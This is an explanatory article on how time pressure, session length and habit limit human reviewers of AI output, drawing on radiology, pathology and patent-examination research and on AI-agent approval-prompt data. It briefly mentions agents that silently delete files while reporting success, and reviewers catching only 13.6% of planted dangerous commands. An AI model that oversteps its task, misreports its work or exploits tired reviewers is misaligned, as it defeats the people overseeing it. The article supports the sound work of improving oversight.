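# How reviewer time and fatigue limit human oversight of AI output

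## What does a human reviewer of AI output do, and why look to radiology?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor, check, correct or stop what AI systems produce. These systems include chatbots, which write answers, and AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks, for instance by editing files or paying an invoice. Much of AI safety policy relies on such oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots tell their users to check the answers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review these demands and object that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

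Time is part of the difficulty. Each check takes seconds or minutes, so one person can do only so many in a working day, and the checking may get worse with hurry, repetition and long hours. Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work, but radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and scans, have published counts of their own disagreements and mistakes since at least 1949.

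### Before the act, after the work, or by sample

Some reviewers approve an action before it happens. For example, someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent asks whether it may delete a folder of old photographs. Programmers call this an approval prompt. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The item (the one thing the reviewer is asked to decide on) is small, often a single line, and the agent waits for the answer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible steps, including payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions.

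Other reviewers check a finished output. An office worker reads the reply that a chatbot has drafted to a customer's complaint, fixes a wrong date and sends it. These reviewers see the whole product but not how it was made. This matters with agents, which can silently delete a file and still hand over a report that looks correct. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from one large company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They also did a good deal of oversight before there was anything to review, by restricting the agent and working out a plan with it.

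Auditing comes later still. For example, a bank's service manager might spend Monday reading 50 of last week's 10,000 chatbot conversations. The audit cannot undo a wrong answer that a customer has already acted on, but it takes little time and gives a rough estimate of how often the chatbot goes wrong. If 2% of the conversations are faulty, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about a third of the time.

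*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) divides the reviewer's possible positions more finely, from setting the goal to investigating an incident, and notes that each comes with different information and a different workload. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that later carry it out. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the user has been notified but has no control. The statement that a human reviews the output is therefore not very informative unless we also know what the human sees and when.

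### What counts as catching a fault

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. The share of faulty items, here 2%, is the prevalence. A reviewer reads all 1,000 and catches 16 of the 20, so her sensitivity is 80%. The other four are misses, which go out to customers. She also flags 49 outputs that have nothing wrong with them. These are false alarms, and they take up someone's time.

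How many of each she produces depends partly on her decision threshold, which is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she flags an item. If she flags at the first hint of doubt, she will catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, and if she waits until she is sure, both numbers fall. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't measure skill, since a reviewer who flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. Overall accuracy is an even worse measure when faults are rare. Our reviewer judges 947 of the 1,000 items correctly, while a colleague who approves them all unread gets 980 right.

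Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It matters for reviewers of AI output because they are judging a machine's suggestions, which are usually fluent.

At two minutes per item, the reviewer needs just over 33 hours to check the 1,000 outputs, which is most of a working week. If her employer halves the time per item and her sensitivity drops to 60%, the job takes under 17 hours, but she misses eight faulty outputs instead of four. Whether the two days saved justify the extra misses depends on how serious the faults are. They would justify missing four more clumsy sentences, but not four more wrong drug doses.

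This arithmetic requires knowing which items were faulty, and employers rarely know that. They do know the approval rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many people click without looking. That may be true, but a perfectly attentive user would approve at least as many if fewer than 3% of the commands were dangerous. Similarly, IMDA advises tracking how often people override an agent because a low rate may point to rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is good. Distinguishing careless review from good output requires planting faults on purpose or finding out afterwards what the reviewers missed.

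### Four things that go by the name of fatigue

Writers on the subject use the word "fatigue" to cover several causes of missed faults. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, lists staff shortages, excess workload, interruptions and the constant repetition of similar tasks, and names fatigue as the theme common to them all. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, observe that much of the literature treats fatigue and tiredness as the same thing. Reducing missed faults requires telling the causes apart, because fixing one does not fix another.

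The simplest cause is too little time. A reviewer may be rested and willing but have only thirty seconds for something that needs three minutes, and more sleep will not fix that. Brady writes that many radiologists feel they report too many studies too quickly.

A second cause is long time on task, meaning how long someone has worked since the last real break. Psychologists began studying this after radar operators were found to detect fewer ships and aircraft as a watch went on, and they named the effect the vigilance decrement. Their laboratory tasks typically last up to an hour, so the effect, where it exists, can appear within an hour even in a well-rested person. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton regard reading scans as similar work, but caution that expertise and the importance of the task may make radiologists behave differently from novices in a laboratory.

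Long hours and lost sleep cause fatigue in the strict sense, a reduced capacity to perform. A ten-minute break does not make up for a night of lost sleep. Brady cites experiments in which lack of sleep impaired some mental tasks as much as alcohol does, and notes that medicine allows far longer shifts than transport or nuclear power.

Habit also limits oversight. After enough harmless prompts, people stop reading them, even if they aren't tired. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue", which is misleading because it doesn't require exhaustion. The company's own figures suggest that exhaustion isn't the only cause. Users reject only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans, and if they were simply exhausted, they would probably approve most of the plans too. The comparison is imperfect, because people can reject a safe plan that they dislike. Giving these users more time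 per prompt wouldn't help, but showing them fewer prompts might.

In a real workplace the causes occur together. A reviewer in the tenth hour of a night shift, with a backlog and a screen full of near-identical requests, is affected by all four, and nobody can tell from that reviewer's error count which one caused the errors.

### Why radiology, and how it finds its own mistakes

Scans are convenient for studying reviewers' errors. Each scan is a single item, with a record of when the radiologist opened it and a written report of what they decided. Hospitals keep the image, so another radiologist can read it again years later. Brady points out that most of medicine leaves no such record, and so there is less research on its errors. Sometimes a later biopsy or operation also shows whether the radiologist was right. People who review AI output fail in similar ways, and in one test that Anthropic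 commissioned, they caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. But there is seldom later evidence to show whether their decisions were right.

Radiologists need outside evidence to discover their misses, because a person who overlooks something doesn't know they have overlooked it. Brady reports estimates that 60 to 80% of reading errors are failures to notice an abnormality rather than misjudgments of one. In an experiment at Harvard's Visual Attention Lab, 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had faded a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

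Brady gives two average error rates for radiologists, 3–5% in day-to-day work and about 30% in retrospective studies. Both could describe the same reader, because the rate depends largely on how many of the scans are abnormal. If one scan in ten shows an abnormality and the reader misses 30% of the abnormal ones, 3% of all the reports are wrong. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* gives prevalence as one reason why routine checks find far less disagreement than research studies do, since many everyday images are normal and most disagreements concern something the first reader overlooked.

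The rest of the gap comes from how each method looks for errors.

In a **second reading**, a colleague reads the same scan, with or without seeing the first report, and somebody compares the two. In the example above, a second reviewer who also catches 80% would find about three of the four faults that the first missed, if the two overlook different things. Often they overlook the same things, because a faint shadow is hard for anyone to see. A disagreement also doesn't prove that the first reader was wrong. Three specialists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without knowing the earlier reports. They differed in a major way from other radiologists' reports 26% of the time, and from their own 32% of the time. Some disagreements also don't matter to the patient. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, lists three papers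 on scans of injured patients in which the first readings conflicted in 26–37% of cases. In one of the three, the second reading changed the patient's care in 2.3%.

Routine peer review has the opposite problem and finds too few errors. Some observers attribute this to reluctance to criticise colleagues. According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, errors are under-reported when departments use the findings to score each radiologist, and reporting rises when they drop the scores and use the cases for teaching. In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (2018), an analysis of 2.9 million examinations, a panel vetted discrepancies flagged by second radiologists or an internal quality check. Such a panel can exclude mere differences of opinion, but errors that nobody flagged remain uncounted.

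**Corrected reports.** When a radiologist or a treating doctor notices a mistake in a report, the radiologist adds a correction called an addendum. Rosenkrantz and Bansal (2016), in *Diagnostic errors in abdominopelvic CT interpretation*, searched almost seven years of reports and found 785 diagnostic errors in 709 addenda, equal to about 0.5% of the reports. In 84.1% of cases, the correction added a finding missing from the original report. The 0.5% figure is perhaps a tenth of the usual estimate of the day-to-day error rate, because an addendum exists only if someone had a reason to look again. A conference study of spine scans, covered by Diagnostic Imaging, found 14 reports with corrected errors and 20 with uncorrected errors, including easily checked ones such as naming the wrong vertebra.

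An interval cancer is a breast cancer found after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Interval cancers are the closest thing radiology has to a check on a reader's work that doesn't depend on a colleague's opinion, but they still require some judgment. Many of these tumours were not visible at the screening, so radiologists have to go back to the old image and decide whether the reader could have seen anything. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, put the share of interval cancers that were true misses at roughly 20–25%.

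That judgement is hard to make consistently. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian programme in which two people had read every screen. Eight had been obvious on the earlier screen, 19 had shown faint or unspecific signs, and 19 had shown nothing that called for a follow-up. The miss rate is 17% if only the obvious ones count and 59% if those with faint or unspecific signs count too. Earlier reviews of older kinds of mammogram found rates from 4 to 40%. Knowing the outcome also raises the figure. In a 1993 study that Brady cites, radiologists saw cancer on 41% of earlier mammograms when they read them blind, and on 75% when they knew what had come later.

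Other misses are found only at the next screening. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* cites studies in which up to half of all cancers, interval or screen-detected, showed some visible finding on an earlier image, though many of these findings were minor and looked benign. Some significant errors are never discovered.

Even where the method works, it yields very few cases. Houssami and Hunter report that most programmes that screen every two years see between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens. If a fifth to a quarter of those are misses, there are about two to five misses per 10,000 screens. To learn whether readers miss more when they are hurried or tired, researchers must therefore either follow a huge number of real screens or build a test set with a far higher proportion of cancers than any clinic would see. Taylor-Phillips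 and Stinton favour the huge studies, because there is reasonable evidence that radiologists read test sets differently from their patients' scans.

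## How much time does one item need, and what is lost when it is cut?

Radiologists spend from about half a minute to almost half an hour on one item. Readers in the British NHS's breast screening programme take 35 to 76 seconds to read a mammogram and 2.81 minutes to read a newer kind that shows the breast in thin layers, according to figures cited in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*. At a London teaching hospital, ordinary X-rays took about a minute and CT scans, which consist of hundreds of cross-sectional images, took 25 minutes, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors* (2020).

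These figures measure how long people take, which may be more or less than they need. A radiologist who spends ten minutes on a scan might do as well in eight, or might already be missing things they would catch with two more minutes. Finding out requires an experiment that varies the time reviewers get and counts what they miss.

### Halving the time

*The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes a pilot study at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey, in which Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested the effect of halving radiologists' reading time. Five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their usual speed, averaging 10 minutes and 9 seconds per scan, and 12 others of similar difficulty in half the time. Together they made 6 major misses in 60 scans at the usual speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed. Five of the 16 were in the simplest class of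 scan, so the hurried radiologists did not miss only subtle findings. If they kept to the time limit, they saved about five hours in total and made ten more major misses, or one for every half hour saved.

The study is too small to show how much harm halving the time does. Even if the 120 readings were independent, the results would fit a rise in major misses of about 3 to 30 percentage points. They weren't independent, because they came from only five people. Two of the five made more mistakes than the others at both speeds, and one missed less when hurried. With two fewer misses at the fast speed, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. What counts as a miss is also a matter of judgment. Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked for a larger study at several hospitals. Their result is a reason to expect harm from halving the time on this kind of scan, but 16 in 60 is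 not a reliable estimate of a hurried reviewer's error rate.

### Where more time stops helping

Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, tested more than two viewing times on a simpler task. They showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people. The observers saw each image for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. The researchers compared sensitivity at a fixed false alarm rate of 20%.

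In a quarter of a second, the observers caught 70% of the obvious cancers but only 30% of the subtle ones, where guessing would have caught 20%. With unlimited time, they caught 98% of the obvious cancers and 74% of the subtle ones. They did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time, but considerably worse with less than four.

Accuracy rises steeply with time at first and then flattens. The difficulty of the item and the reviewer both affect how high it gets and how soon it flattens. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, 16 radiologists did far better than chance on chest X-rays they saw for a fifth of a second, while medical students performed at chance.

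An employer who cuts the time per item loses little if reviewers are on the flat part of the curve, and a lot if they are on the steep part. Extra time on the flat part may even do harm. In an experiment published in 1981, findings that trainee radiologists reported near the end of a search were more often false alarms than real abnormalities.

The four-second figure itself doesn't apply to ordinary work. Oestmann's observers were looking for one disease, and two thirds of the patients had it. A working radiologist also checks the ribs and the heart and writes a report, which helps to explain why an X-ray took about a minute in London. The Monmouth study of abdominal CT scans compared only two reading times, five and ten minutes. The results suggest that accuracy still improves quickly with more time at five minutes, but the study didn't test whether fifteen minutes would have been better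 than ten.

CT scans take longer to read partly because there is so much to look at. Diagnostic Imaging describes an eye-tracking study in which 13 radiologists searched chest scans containing 157 lung nodules. They took 3 minutes and 16 seconds on average and searched only 26.7% of the lung tissue. In 990 of the 992 correct detections, the reader's gaze had come close to the nodule. Individual readers found between 47 and 114 nodules, and those who searched more of the lung tended to find more. Readers also recognised only between 47% and 83% of the nodules that came near their gaze. More time would help them search more of the lung, but searching more would not help them recognise the nodules they had looked near and missed.

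### Less than a second per image

In a malpractice case that attracted attention in 2020, a radiologist had missed bleeding around a patient's brain. Keystroke records showed that the radiologist spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a scan of the head and neck, which the patient's lawyer argued was careless because it averaged half a second per image. Such cases contribute to the debate over whether to cap radiologists' speed or caseload.

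Half a second per image sounds reckless, but it isn't far from normal. A group of radiologists and vision scientists estimated the usual figure in 2022, as follows:

1. A radiologist in private practice in the United States does work worth about 14,000 billing units a year, or about 63 per working day.
2. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis is worth 1.82 units, so a day's work is about 34 scans.
3. The average CT examination had 679 images in 2010, which makes about 23,000 images a day.
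4. Seven hours of uninterrupted reading would allow 1.1 seconds per image. Taking off 90 minutes for phone calls, breaks and consultations leaves 0.86 seconds.

This rough calculation assumes a radiologist who reads only abdominal CT, but the same numbers give just under ten minutes per scan, close to the ten minutes that the radiologists in Sokolovskaya's study took.

Time per image is a poor measure of how carefully a radiologist reads a scan. A computer can divide the same scan into slices 5 millimetres or 1 millimetre thick, and the thinner slices produce five times as many images. Radiologists scroll through these as if watching a film, and experience suggests that they often ignore whole series of images unless they have a problem to solve. Time per scan is more informative, but it also means little unless we know how hard the scan is to read.

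### What people do when they hurry

Time pressure might make someone take in information less well, lean towards one answer, or settle for less evidence. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these effects in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*. They asked 37 students and 19 pathologists, the doctors who examine cells and tissue, to judge whether each picture of a single white blood cell showed a "blast", a cell associated with acute leukaemia. In some blocks of 100 pictures, participants had five seconds per picture and instructions to be accurate, and in others they had one second and instructions to be quick.

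The researchers fitted a mathematical model in which evidence builds up until the person has enough to answer. Under time pressure, both groups answered with less evidence, but their tendency to call a cell cancerous didn't noticeably change. Answering with less evidence differs from shifting the threshold for calling a cell cancerous, because a reviewer who stops too early can make more misses and more false alarms at once.

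The loss of accuracy was modest. If participants favoured neither answer, their scores correspond to a fall from about 91% to 89% correct among experienced pathologists, 87% to 82% among less experienced ones, and 77% to 73% among students. Only the students' loss was statistically significant. These results don't show that experts can be hurried safely, because only 18 pathologists' results were usable and both groups of pathologists got slightly worse. Each picture also contained a single cell, so participants didn't have to search for anything.

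Trueblood and colleagues cite another study, in which search was a larger part of the work. Laboratory technologists screened slides of cells for abnormalities with the help of an automated system. When their time per slide fell by about a quarter, from 5 minutes to 3.7, their false negatives nearly doubled, from 3.8% to 7.0%.

### Why slow readings can have more errors

Hospital records sometimes seem to contradict this. In a 2023 study, Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues compared 564 scans of the brain, spine and neighbouring areas on which radiologists had made errors with 1,019 on which they hadn't. They matched the scans by radiologist and type of examination. The scans with errors had taken longer to read, 16.3 minutes on average against 14.8. The link between reading time and errors was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as weekend work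 and the number of scans read in the shift.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports that the researchers suggest complicated scans and interruptions explain the longer times. They measured reading time as the time since the radiologist finished the previous report, so it includes any phone calls in between. The longer times therefore don't show that those radiologists should have read faster.

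An invented example shows how difficulty alone could produce the result. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 easy scans at 10 minutes each and gets 2 wrong, and 100 hard scans at 20 minutes each and gets 10 wrong. The misread scans took just over 18 minutes on average, and the others just under 15. Halving the time may well still lead this radiologist to make more errors on both kinds. An employer considering such a cut needs to know how it would affect the reading of the same scan, which a comparison of hard scans with easy ones can't show.

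The London study in AuntMinnieEurope found no clear difference in reading time between scans with errors and scans read correctly. Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at the hospital, took 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays on which a colleague had overlooked something. He compared each with a similar scan that the same person had read correctly at about the same time of day. The CT scans with errors had taken 25.8 minutes to read and the others 25.0. But reading times varied so widely that the data also fit a difference of eight minutes in either direction, about a third of the usual reading time. Such comparisons are also hard to interpret because describing an abnormality takes time, so a radiologist who overlooks one will finish sooner for that reason alone.

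The effect of reading speed may also depend on the kind of error. *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) examined 254 errors, of which 190 were abnormalities nobody had noticed and 64 were abnormalities noticed but misjudged. Radiologists read 6.01 scans an hour in the shifts when they overlooked something and 5.03 in the shifts when they misjudged something. Haste may therefore cause people to overlook things, while misjudgments may happen on difficult scans that take a long time anyway. That would help reconcile the records with the experiments. However, the study had no error-free scans for comparison, so it couldn't show that faster reading increases errors overall.

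Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied 5,191 CT scans of the colon, which seven radiologists at two hospitals had searched for cancers and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. They partly avoided the problem by measuring only the time each radiologist spent on scans he or she reported as clear, which required no measuring or describing of polyps. Radiologists who were slower than their colleagues at the same hospital found slightly more polyps, and the share of their findings that proved correct was no lower. Each 16% increase in time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate.

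This is weak evidence because it comes from only seven people, and the slower readers may have been more careful. The pattern was reversed between the two hospitals. Radiologists at one averaged 34.6 minutes on clear scans and found polyps in 9.5% of patients. Those at the other averaged 17.4 minutes and found polyps in 12.2%. Differences in patients or software could explain that. Obaro and colleagues propose a minimum of 20 minutes per scan, but they took this number from the average time for the first scan of the day at the faster hospital, not from a point at which they saw detection level off.

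### What happens when patent examiners get fewer hours

The best evidence on cutting reviewers' time in real work comes from patent examiners, who read an application, search for earlier inventions like it and decide whether the applicant deserves a patent. The United States Patent Office gives them a set number of hours per application and reduces those hours by 10 to 15% at each promotion to a higher pay grade. For applications about artificial intelligence, an examiner at the lowest grade in the table below gets 45.1 hours, and one at the top grade gets 23.4.

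Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study what happens when the same person has less time. They followed the decisions of about 9,000 examiners from one promotion to the next, using 1.4 million applications decided by July 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so examiners don't get easier ones after a promotion. This addresses the main weakness of the hospital records, where a scan's difficulty affects both the time spent on it and the errors made.

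| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, simple tools | Rise in share granted since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
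| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

As patent examiners' hours per application roughly halved, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 68%. The increase came in jumps when examiners were promoted, whereas growing experience or laxity would have produced a steadier trend. Examiners who stayed long enough in a grade began to grant fewer patents again, perhaps because they learned to find objections faster.

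Patent examiners who run out of time err toward approval because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. People checking a chatbot's long answer often work under a similar rule, since the answer goes out if they find nothing wrong in the time they have.

Obviousness made up a smaller share of the objections raised by examiners with fewer hours. It is the most laborious objection to make because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. These examiners also supplied a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less.

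The additional patents that examiners granted when they had less time were probably weaker than usual, rather than good applications that examiners with more time would have been too strict to approve. Frakes and Wasserman tested this by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at the top grade were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded in both places than those granted at GS-7, against an average of 44%. However, a foreign refusal doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid.

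Promotion changes more than the time examiners have. At the top two steps in the table, they also gain the right to sign decisions without a supervisor, so some of the increase at those steps may come from lighter supervision. But the share granted also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no such right, and lighter supervision wouldn't obviously make examiners drop the most laborious objection. Examiners may also learn to make an application acceptable by agreeing on changes to its wording. *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu, 2021) studies these "examiner's amendments". If they account for part of the increase, some of the additional patents are applications that the examiner fixed. We can't tell from the foreign results, because the other offices may have been judging different wording.

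Even with these doubts, this is much stronger evidence than the radiology studies of reading time. It covers experts making real decisions about long documents, on a far larger scale than any experiment, and the cuts in time didn't depend on how hard the documents were. It also shows that cutting reviewers' time can make their decisions considerably worse even when they have many hours per item. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7, the office would grant about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, they later estimated that more examination would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million on patent applications and lawsuits alone.

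## Do reviewers miss more as a session goes on, and when faults are rare?

Giving reviewers enough time for each item won't help much if their attention fades after half an hour. Royal Air Force radar operators first showed this decline, called the vigilance decrement, during the Second World War. They detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the decline in a laboratory by asking RAF observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They did worse after half an hour, and he recommended that nobody do such work for longer than that at a stretch.

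Safety rules still follow this reasoning. European airport screeners must stop looking at X-rays of bags after 20 minutes, and British guidance for laboratories that check cervical smears calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. The evidence behind such limits comes almost entirely from laboratory experiments. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four that looked for it in people doing their real jobs.

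Mackworth's observers had one chance to see each double jump and could not control the pace. Most reviewers can look at an item for longer if they are unsure, so their detection rate may not fall in the same way.

### Laboratory readings of scans

*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed six experiments in which qualified readers worked through a set of scans. It estimated how their performance changed between the first scan and the last. Two of the experiments were similar enough to merge, leaving five results.

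| Scans read in one session | Change in sensitivity (percentage points) | Change in share of healthy scans correctly cleared (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | +3 (not significant) |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | +5 (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (not significant) | +27 |
| 50 women's mammograms | −7 (not significant) | +7 (not significant) |
| 27 women's mammograms | +15 | +8 |

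Readers of the chest CT scans got much worse over the session, while readers of 27 mammograms got better. Readers of the bone X-rays found about the same share of fractures at the end as at the beginning and raised far fewer false alarms. In all four experiments with timing data, people sped up by 9 to 23% as they went along.

The CT experiment was most like Mackworth's clock. A computer scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down over a doubtful spot. Of the scans that contained a nodule, readers were fully confident about 61% in the first 25 scans and about 32% in the last 25.

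Still, 41 points seems suspiciously large for an effect of time on task. The experiments were not designed to measure that effect, and most used only a few orderings of the scans, so readers would have appeared to decline if harder scans came late. The readers also knew that lapses in attention would not harm any patient.

### The English breast-screening trial

England's breast screening programme offered a way to test, on real patients, whether reviewers miss more as a session goes on. Two people read every woman's mammograms, working through batches of about 40 women, usually in the same order. If both readers tire towards the end of a batch, they will usually be tired when they read the same women's mammograms. Asking one reader to start from the other end would avoid this and cost almost nothing. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography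 Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as highly skilled and pressurised, but repetitive and often not intellectually challenging. Psychologists would expect performance to decline during work of this kind.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that ran for a year at each of 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each of about 37,700 batches of mammograms to one of two groups. In half the batches the two readers worked in the same order, and in the other half they worked in opposite orders. If readers missed more cancers as they tired, working in opposite orders would let a fresh reader catch some of what a tired colleague had missed. The two would disagree more often, the colleagues who settle disagreements would call back more women for tests, and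 the programme would find more cancers.

The expected changes did not appear. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of the women whose readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% of the others. The readers disagreed about 3.43% of women in the first group and 3.48% in the second, and the programme called back 4.14% and 4.17%. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, an increase of 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 points, excludes an increase that large.

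The trial showed that reversing the order doesn't help, but it didn't rule out a decline in readers' performance during a session. In laboratories, the decline is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, so some sessions may have been too short to show the full decline. The second reader could see the first reader's decision at 30 of the 46 centres, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the decision was hidden.

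A more direct check is to follow each reader through the batch. A reader's odds of finding a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048, where 1 means no change). But the share of women whom a reader wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. An earlier pilot study at one centre had found a hint of this drop. Seven readers recalled more women among the first ten after a break than among the next ten (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*).

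### Two hundred women without a break

Many readers go straight from one batch to the next. For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's time stamps to join these batches, and treated a session as over only after 20 minutes without a decision. This let them follow readers through up to 200 women, which takes two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds each. They also had three years of follow-up, so they could count the 2,046 women whose cancer was found only after screening, as well as the 8,761 whose cancer screening had found.

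The share of women recalled fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman. The mean time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, with half of that drop within the first 20 women. Sensitivity didn't change significantly. The researchers concluded that these readers had no vigilance decrement, and that screening programmes should let readers choose how long to read.

The fall in recalls seems to be real. It appeared whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so it can't be due to which women came first. It also appeared in sessions of every length, so it can't be due to readers who work quickly and recall few women choosing longer sessions.

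Over a working day, readers came to require more evidence before recalling a woman, but they didn't get better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the change as an improvement in accuracy, which it was for healthy women. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the day and 3.5% by the 200th woman, and a break of 20 minutes or more brought the rate part of the way back up.

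The finding about missed cancers is less certain than the study's size suggests, because fewer than 11,000 of the million women had cancer. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women read, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, or 40 steps of five, this small effect compounds to an odds ratio of 0.92, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.03. Because cancer is rare, the odds of finding one are nearly equal to the rate. The best estimate is therefore that readers find about 8% fewer cancers per thousand women by the end of such a session, but the data are compatible with anything from 21% fewer to 3% more.

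The readers could also stop when they liked. If someone took a break because they felt their attention slipping, the analysis counted their later reading as a new session. The result therefore applies to people who chose to carry on, and it may not hold for people whose employer makes them read 200 in a row.

### Norwegian radiologists

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied the same question in 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme, and did find a decline. The estimates below are adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists.

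| Position since last break of 15 minutes | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 readings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 4.0 | 5.4% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 3.9 | 4.9% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.6 | 3.9% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.4 | 3.3% |

The Norwegian and English results are close. The Norwegian radiologists found 10% fewer cancers per thousand readings at the 200th position than at the 10th, and the best estimate for the English readers is a fall of about 8% over 200 women. Only the Norwegian fall could be distinguished from zero, because that study had nearly three times as many readings. In both countries, readers also sped up and raised fewer false alarms.

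The Norwegian decline may not mean that the radiologists' performance worsened. When there was a long backlog, staff sometimes told radiologists about suspicious mammograms so that they could read those first. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per thousand readings in the first three positions of a session, and 3.8 per thousand after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their estimates, but if suspicious mammograms were also moved into the positions just after those, the remaining early readings would have included more cancers, and more obvious ones, than the later readings.

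Another weakness of the study could hide part of a real decline. It counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, and it had no data on interval cancers. Both radiologists normally read the women's images in the same order, so a cancer that both overlooked near the end of a long list would not be counted as missed.

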